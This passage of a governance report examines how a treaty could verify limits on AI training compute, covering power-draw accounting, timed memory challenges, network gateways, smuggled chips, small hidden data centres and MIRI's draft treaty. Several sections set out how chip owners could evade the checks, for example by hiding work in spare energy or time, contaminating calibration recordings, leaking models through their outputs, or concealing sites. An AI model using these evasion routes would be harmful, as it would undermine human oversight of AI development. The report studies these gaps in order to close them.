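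Honest records must also pass the checks. If ordinary faults made one honest record in a thousand fail, 3,000 checks would produce about three failures at an honest site. A site without faults that falsified 0.1 percent of its records would produce about the same number. The two sides would need to agree on how to investigate each mismatch, and the sealed facility would have to reproduce results very reliably.

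A small false fraction still matters more in a larger fleet. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. Of that, 0.1 percent is 1.3 × 10^24, which is above the strictest proposed limit of 10^24. The verifier needs 30,000 checks to have the same chance of exposing a false fraction of 0.01 percent.

### Work that leaves no record

Sampling can only test records that exist. An owner could train a forbidden model inside the boundary and store or use it there. The gateway makes it hard to take the model out but doesn't prevent the training. The verifier therefore also has to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues call *compute accounting*. They describe three methods that use sensors outside the chips.

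The simplest method compares the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40 percent utilisation, declared work of 10^25 operations would take 6.9 million chip-hours, leaving little time unexplained. But if the owner's engineers had secretly reached 50 percent, the same work would take only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 hidden operations.

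A second method estimates the number of operations from electricity use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from NVIDIA A100s to calculate how much work an owner could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy needed for one operation varied by a factor of 25, mainly with the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, an operation may take from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The owner can run the declared work at the low end of this range and use the energy saved for hidden work at 0.51 picojoules per operation.

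Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. As a fraction of that capacity, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of

2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the energy limit. The 2.14 is the range of possible energy use (1.09 picojoules) divided by 0.51, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle. The second expression is the time limit. Its factor of 2 is there because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

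The two limits are equal at *h* = 0.42, where the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. Large training runs often have a utilisation close to this, where the meter rules out almost nothing that would fit into the chip's spare time. Perhaps no real schedule can reach the upper bound of 1.16, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hid at least 0.41 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

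The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier can repeat the declared work under the conditions it observed and the owner accepts further restrictions. If the same fraction applied to H100s, 10,000 of them could perform 10^24 hidden operations in about 20 days, but would need more than five years for 10^26. Power accounting could therefore support a high limit on the size of training runs, but not a low one at large sites.

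The third method compares the pattern of power use with recordings of permitted work. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current sensor around the supply cable of one H200. The detector learned only from idling and inference, and flagged anything that didn't match them. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in any of five ways. When training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier detectors that learned from examples of training had caught as little as 43 percent of some disguised jobs.

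This is the most encouraging result for power sensors so far, but Kimpson used a small model on one chip and did not test disguises that the owner had adapted to the detector. The detector also depends on clean calibration recordings from the owner's chips. When 90 seconds of training got into about 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector missed all of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm about the declared work. The verifier therefore has to control what runs during the recording.

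One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is not enough to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could not visit every chip that raised an alarm, so each alarm would have to trigger an automatic check, such as re-executing the work declared for that minute.

### Timed memory challenges

A timed memory challenge is a stricter version of the test that fills a server's memory with random data to show that there is no room for a hidden job. The verifier requests a hash that the chip can calculate only by reading all of the data, and measures how long the answer takes. An H100 can read 80 gigabytes from its own memory in about 0.03 seconds. Fetching the data from the host's memory over PCIe takes at least 1.25 seconds, and fetching it from a neighbouring GPU over NVLink takes about 0.18 seconds.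 A late answer suggests that the data was stored outside the chip's own memory.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested challenges of this kind on GPUs without relying on trusted firmware. They also designed puzzles that occupy the processor, including large matrix multiplications whose answers are much easier to check than to calculate. They describe the results as heuristic indicators of use, not proof.

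The main drawback of a memory challenge is that it interrupts the server's other work. Filling the GPU and host memory of a DGX H100 through a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half minutes. The owner could also save a hidden job to disk before the challenge and resume it later. To prevent this, the verifier could fill the disks as well, but that could take hours, so it would probably do so rarely and use short, unannounced memory challenges more often.

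### Where to draw the boundary

Inference is well suited to this approach because little data has to leave the chips. The 40 gigabytes per second from a site of 100,000 GPUs is less than a monitoring device beside a single H100 server may have to handle during training. If each of the 12,500 servers sent 100 gigabytes per second, they would fill the 1,260 petabytes of storage in 17 minutes.

A verifier of training can therefore either put the boundary around the entire training cluster and check only the data that enters and the model that leaves, or add taps inside the cluster that record small random samples. A large boundary is cheaper to monitor but gives the owner more opportunity to run hidden work. Cankaya and colleagues leave the internal taps to later work.

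At an inference site, the verifier can draw monitored boundaries around smaller groups of chips. A group of 256 H100s can perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. If every such group had its own gateway, a hidden run of 10^24 operations would have to last longer than 90 days or send data across a monitored connection. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 390 gateways.

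If data is still encrypted when it passes the gateway, the hash covers the encrypted version, and the sealed facility needs the key to check it. The operator can store each key with the data and use it only after the session has ended. But a cloud company may not have its customers' keys, in which case the AI developers that rent the chips would have to store them.

The owner might also hide information in traffic that looks normal. If re-execution has to tolerate small differences, the largest remaining channel is the model's own answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-execution would prevent most of this leakage. The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, and it can't stop information that leaves by another route, such as a radio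 signal or a disk that someone carries out.

For this reason, the boundary needs guards and cameras at all times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. One guard post staffed around the clock needs more than four full-time people. If ten posts needed 42 people at $100,000 each, they would cost $4.2 million a year. That is $42 per chip at a site with 100,000 chips, but $4,200 per chip at a site with 1,000. The approach therefore works best when owners concentrate their chips in a few large data centres. It also covers only sites the verifier knows about.

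### What exists and what is still a design

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and programmable taps | Products for 10 to 400 gigabits per second; the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps | Tests against a state that tries to defeat them |
| Active warden | Devices for 100-gigabit links that one owner trusts | A version that two rivals can check |
| Complete gateway | A specification, and a software simulation running at 39 megabits per second | A working device |
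| Exact re-execution of inference | Software that works under fixed conditions | A trial with a whole site's records |
| Re-execution of training | A few experiments | A reliable way to detect invented histories |
| Power sensing | Tests on individual A100s and an H200 | Tests on full servers, with an owner who adapts |
| Memory challenges | Tests on GPUs | Tests across a site |
| Sealed facility | Outline designs | A building and equipment that rival states accept |

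Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. That seems plausible, because the design combines existing kinds of equipment. Making the other checks reliable will probably take longer, especially those for training and for work that leaves no record.

### H100 and Ascend sites

The gateway works the same way at H100 and Ascend sites because it handles ordinary network traffic and does not depend on the accelerators. The network interface built into the Ascend 910 makes it harder to place taps inside a cluster, but does not affect the gateway at the edge of the site. A CloudMatrix 384 could have its own boundary, which would enclose slightly more computing power than a group of 256 H100s.

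Re-execution is harder for Ascends. The verifier needs Ascend chips, or an accurate simulation of them, to reproduce their rounding exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite published models of the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips, but mention none for Huawei's. China could supply Ascends for the sealed facility, and the verifier would not have to trust them. An American verifier might need a licence from its own government to use them. The power measurements also come from NVIDIA chips, so researchers would have to repeat them on the 910B and 910C.

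Harack and colleagues, writing from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, found that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, most clearly agreements to pool resources for a common goal. They judged that states could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sharing state can tolerate the risk of misuse. They concluded that rules on what data centres may compute could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort.

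They describe two ways to verify such rules. One uses the confidential computing features already in some chips. It could start sooner on H100s than on older Ascends, but attacks like TEE.fail have since made it less convincing. The other uses network devices and enclosures, as Cankaya and colleagues do, and could cover both makes of chip. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are still unclear.

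A five-year effort that began in December 2026 would end in December 2031, when even the last H100s sold would probably be out of use, and many of the newest 910Cs might be too. But the gateway doesn't depend on the chip model, so the same equipment could monitor their replacements.

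## Chips that are hidden, refused or not worth fitting

Modules, enclosures and guarded boundaries only work if the verifier knows where the chips are and can get to them. Some owners will hide their chips, and others will declare them but refuse any device. Some chips will also be too old or too scattered to be worth fitting.

### Smuggled and missing chips

American export controls provide the best evidence of how well a maker and a government can track chips that buyers want to hide. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, reported finding 32 NVIDIA B300s, which are barred from sale to China, in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that Lava found them through monitoring systems linked to that network. HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026) identifies the source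 as DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes GPU readings and was accessible without a password. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. NVIDIA replied that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" and remains a non-factor.

The 32 chips Lava found fill only four servers, but Lava found them because of a missing password, so the discovery is weak evidence of how many better-hidden chips there are. NVIDIA's description is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling if the comparison is with world sales, since 450,000 H100-equivalents are about 2 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. They are also about 16 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies, which is the share a treaty verifier would care about.

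Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company accused of having fewer chips than it ordered, shows how unreliable a chip maker's own records can be. NVIDIA says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). NVIDIA had also given American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through other hardware companies, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. NVIDIA told the officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. This doesn't prove that the chips went to China, but it does mean that a verifier should check NVIDIA's sales records against customs data and its own inspections.

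Criminal cases give some idea of how chips are smuggled. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American federal cases since 2025 in which people used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in 2026 with illegally exporting B300s. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but this evidence is more ambiguous because a Chinese company could have trained those models on chips it rented abroad.

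### How small a data centre can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. (Epoch's figure for power use implies closer to 7,000.) Cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable. A 10-megawatt data centre needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual beside a building that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

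A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records are also less useful for finding sites this small, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a hundred H100s.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten say intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

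Clymer's sites were not hidden on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tried to conceal sites, nobody could rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The state could avoid the public grid, for example. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. They also cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the computing power of a 10-megawatt site today would need only 2.4 megawatts in three years.

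One proposed hiding place is the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied a hypothetical underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 75 to 100 sealed pods and up to 200 megawatts. Power and cooling would be manageable, but large training runs need constant repairs by hand. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working cluster, and its hum would be hard to distinguish from other coastal machinery. Construction would be much harder to hide, since only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables the cluster would need. Teague and colleagues conclude that a disused mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be an easier hiding place for a cheating state.

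Verifiers can also look for the builders, technicians and suppliers of specialised parts that a data centre needs, any of whom might talk or leave records. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms. All of these methods get weaker as sites shrink, because a small site employs fewer people and buys less.

### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping new chips under control, stopping controlled chips from breaking the rules, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They ask which task becomes impossible first as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls.

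New chips come from a few factories that depend on a few suppliers, so a verifier can follow each chip from the production line. If this tracking failed, states could halt production. If a controlled chip's use were in doubt, they could cut its power as a last resort. Both remedies work equally well whether a violation requires 100,000 chips or 100, although the cost rises as more owners become able to cheat. Hidden chips allow no such last resort, because states can't cut power to a site they haven't found.

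Lowering the limit greatly reduces the number of chips needed to reach it. The table shows how many H100s could reach each of three possible limits in one year at 40 percent utilisation, assuming about one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Power | What the site could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 7,900 | 8 MW | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
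| 10^25 operations | 790 | 0.8 MW | A hotel or supermarket |
| 10^24 operations | 79 | 0.08 MW | A shipping container |

A hidden site that could break the highest of these limits within a year would be close to the size that satellites can find. A site a hundred times smaller could break the lowest limit in the same time. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the 32 chips in China Telecom's network could perform 10^24 operations in about a year.

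*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years to prevent the same capability.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster, which is the perhaps one million chips that remain unaccounted for once researchers have traced most of those sold. This bound rules out a secret project with many millions of chips but does little to support a low limit on training runs.

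### What MIRI's draft requires of existing chips

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is the source of the 10^24 limit, contains the most detailed plan for chips already in use. It would also require every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Two DGX H100 servers would stay just within this second limit. So would five of Huawei's older Atlas 800 servers, whose 40 Ascend 910s have as much memory as 16 H100s. A single NVL72 rack would exceed it.

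Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to gather these groups and submit a register of chip types, quantities, serial numbers and locations. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. An appendix sets out a more gradual search, starting with the largest clusters:

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding it | What happens to the chips |
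|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | They usually stay in place, with monitoring added |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Monitoring starts, and chips move if the site can't be secured |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | They move to a secured facility |
| 16 to 100 | Two years | They move to a secured facility |
| 16 or fewer | None | They may stay where they are |

The appendix therefore gives the smallest clusters much longer than the 120 days in the treaty text. This seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Most of the world's computing power is in large data centres, so the first ten days would still bring most of it under control.

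### When the owner refuses a module

Under MIRI's draft, an owner whose chips are moved to a monitored site still owns them and can use them over the network, the way cloud customers already use chips. Inspectors travel with the shipment and check serial numbers at both ends. If an American owner refused to move its chips, the government might be able to take them by eminent domain, but it would have to pay compensation.

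Seals and cameras at the site show whether anyone has opened or removed a server. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Sealing each of the 500,000 or so H100 servers outside China would take over 20 times as many seals, so inspectors would probably seal rooms or rows of racks instead.

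Cameras and seals do not show what the chips are computing. If the verifier has no other way to find out, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm a shutdown much more easily than a computation. They can seal a hall's power switch in the off position, and a meter on the supply cable should then read almost zero.

At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, switching off an H100 that would otherwise be rented out continuously would cost its owner about $24,000 a year, nearly the price of the chip. Fitting a server with network cards and an enclosure would cost about $4,300 per chip over two years. Owners might still refuse the module if they had something to hide or feared that it would leak their secrets.

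A state that suspects an undeclared site can ask for a *challenge inspection*, which is an inspection on demand. In MIRI's draft, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers weighing up to 160 tonnes in total, which would be very hard to remove in a day. A hundred H100s fill only 13 servers, and a secret model fits on a few drives, so preventing their removal from a small site depends on the searches at the gate.

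A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each block challenge inspections on their own territory. The executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be its first members. A refusal would be suspicious, but it would not show other states what was inside the site. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. That is enough to follow up good intelligence, but not to search among the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts that researchers estimate exist worldwide.

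These measures also need the owner's government to cooperate. If a state stays outside the treaty, the draft relies on sanctions and on refusing to sell it chips. If those fail, the draft relies on stronger action to disrupt the state's AI development.

### Four ways to deal with chips not worth fitting

Governments could buy old chips from their owners, and Scher and colleagues also propose cheaper electricity for owners who move chips to monitored sites. At Stoa's price of $9,490 each, buying all one to two million A100s would cost between $9.5 billion and $19 billion, while power sensors for the servers that hold them would cost about $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion. A trade-in programme makes more sense for small groups of chips that are hard to inspect. A government could compensate the owners partly with computing time at a monitored site, which would cost it less than replacing the chips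 with new ones. But it would have to outbid smugglers, and A100 prices in China have tripled.

*Destruction* is the only option that permanently ends the need for monitoring. MIRI's draft treats a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and bans the sale of its parts without permission. This caution is reasonable, given how many broken H100s and A100s Chinese workshops repair. Inspectors would have to confirm a chip's identity before destroying it, because an owner could hand over a worthless board with a copied label and keep the real chip.

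Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips. A state that broke the treaty would then have to rebuild its chip industry, which might take a decade or more, whereas a state with chips in storage could start training within days. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of existing AI models, and they believe states can track the chips and check how they are used. The argument for destruction is stronger for A100s than for newer chips, since A100s make up only about one percent of the computing power sold and their owners would lose less.

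Small, separate groups of chips may not be worth fitting with modules. MIRI's draft agreement allows groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents to go unmonitored, as long as nobody links them with fast connections or uses them together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation would need two years to reach 10^24 operations.

This works for chips already scattered among universities and small companies. It would not work for large fleets, and the draft forbids owners from splitting up clusters to escape monitoring. Four million H100s would make 250,000 groups of 16, far too many to inspect. Someone secretly training a model across 100 of those groups could reach 10^24 operations in 18 days. Slow connections would make such a run less efficient, but Baker and colleagues note that training across many small clusters is increasingly successful.

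The last option is to let old chips age under a production cap. MIRI's draft lets the executive council limit the number of new AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. The cap would keep states from stockpiling chips they could use after leaving the treaty. But the main reason to expect old chips to become unimportant is that new ones soon outnumber them, and a cap would prevent that. H100s and 910Cs would remain a large share of the world's stock until they wore out.

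Chips wear out slowly. If 6 percent fail each year and nobody repairs them, 73 percent still work after five years and 54 percent after ten. Owners normally retire chips sooner because newer ones use less electricity for the same work, but a cap would give them less opportunity to do so. States that choose a cap should therefore plan to monitor old chips for longer, or give an owner a new chip only when the owner hands in an old one to be destroyed.

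### Registering old chips and exempting consumer GPUs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the governance part of the flexHEG report, is less strict. It proposes a census of AI chips without modules, drawn from makers' records and any government registers. States might then recall and retrofit some of these chips. The rest would stay on a register, and inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the registered owner still has each chip and hasn't added it to a powerful undeclared cluster. Aarne and Petrie would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, because a register costs little and would make stricter control easier later.

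They expect the census to cover most chips, since a few large companies own them and already keep records for export control. But they accept that it can't rule out a secret government data centre, partly because a government could make companies falsify their records. They aim to reduce the missing computing power until it is comparable to other small sources, such as consumer GPUs.

Consumer GPUs, sold mainly for video games, could probably be exempt. NVIDIA's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie argue that there are too few of them for anyone to gather a very large cluster, and that trying would be conspicuous. Inspectors would notice the cards in data centres, and distributors could show on request that a random sample went to ordinary customers. A small tax on fast networking features could also discourage makers from selling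 consumer cards that are easy to combine. Criminals could still use a few cards to adapt or run existing models, but recalling all the cards already sold would be impractical.

Aarne and Petrie can tolerate these gaps because they want a treaty to control the most powerful models of the day. They expect whoever has the most computing power to stay ahead and to use that lead to defend against weaker systems. Scher and colleagues want to prevent certain capabilities from appearing anywhere, so they worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if it is a small share of the total. The exemption for gaming cards is reasonable given Aarne and Petrie's goal, but given Scher and colleagues' goal it is safe only while a dangerous model needs far more computation than a hidden stack of cards can supply. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, which is why MIRI's draft also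 restricts research on them.

### Whether physical control can replace modules

States have a good case for doing without modules on old chips. Inspectors, seals and power switches already exist and require no help from NVIDIA or Huawei. A module would need many of them anyway, because someone has to find the chip and check that nobody has tampered with the module. Scher and colleagues think that gathering chips in monitored sites is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them. Owners might not have to switch everything off, because slow cables between servers would block most large training runs without stopping inference. Inspectors can check the cables by looking at them.

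Guarding a large site of 100,000 chips is also cheap, at about $42 per chip per year. Even if inspectors and cameras cost ten times as much, the two-year total would be well below the $4,300 per chip for network cards and an enclosure.

Physical control alone can confirm where a chip is and whether it is on, but not what it is computing. Slow cables don't affect training inside one server or one CloudMatrix. An owner who wants to use the chips fully therefore needs a device that provides evidence, such as a module in the server or a gateway at the edge of the site. Without one, the verifier must either trust the owner or switch the chips off, and few governments would keep thousands of valuable chips idle for years. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that reliable checks on what chips are doing would make states more willing to join, because permitted work could continue.

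Governments would also find it hard to accept permanent inspectors at military and intelligence sites. MIRI's draft would give foreign inspectors less access there and use more automatic monitoring, so the most sensitive sites would depend most on devices. Guards are too expensive for small sites, and moving the chips to a larger site would usually be cheaper than guarding them or fitting them with modules where they are.

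The case for retrofitting also depends on how long physical control has to last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades, and they expect technical monitoring to replace some of the inspections. They think engineers could retrofit old chips in one to two years if states were already tracking them, but that timeline is probably realistic only for simple devices such as power sensors. For H100s, which may have only a few years of service left, guards, slow cables and a sensor or gateway for each site look more practical than a complex module in every server. A production cap would weaken this argument, because the chips might then stay in use well into the 2030s.
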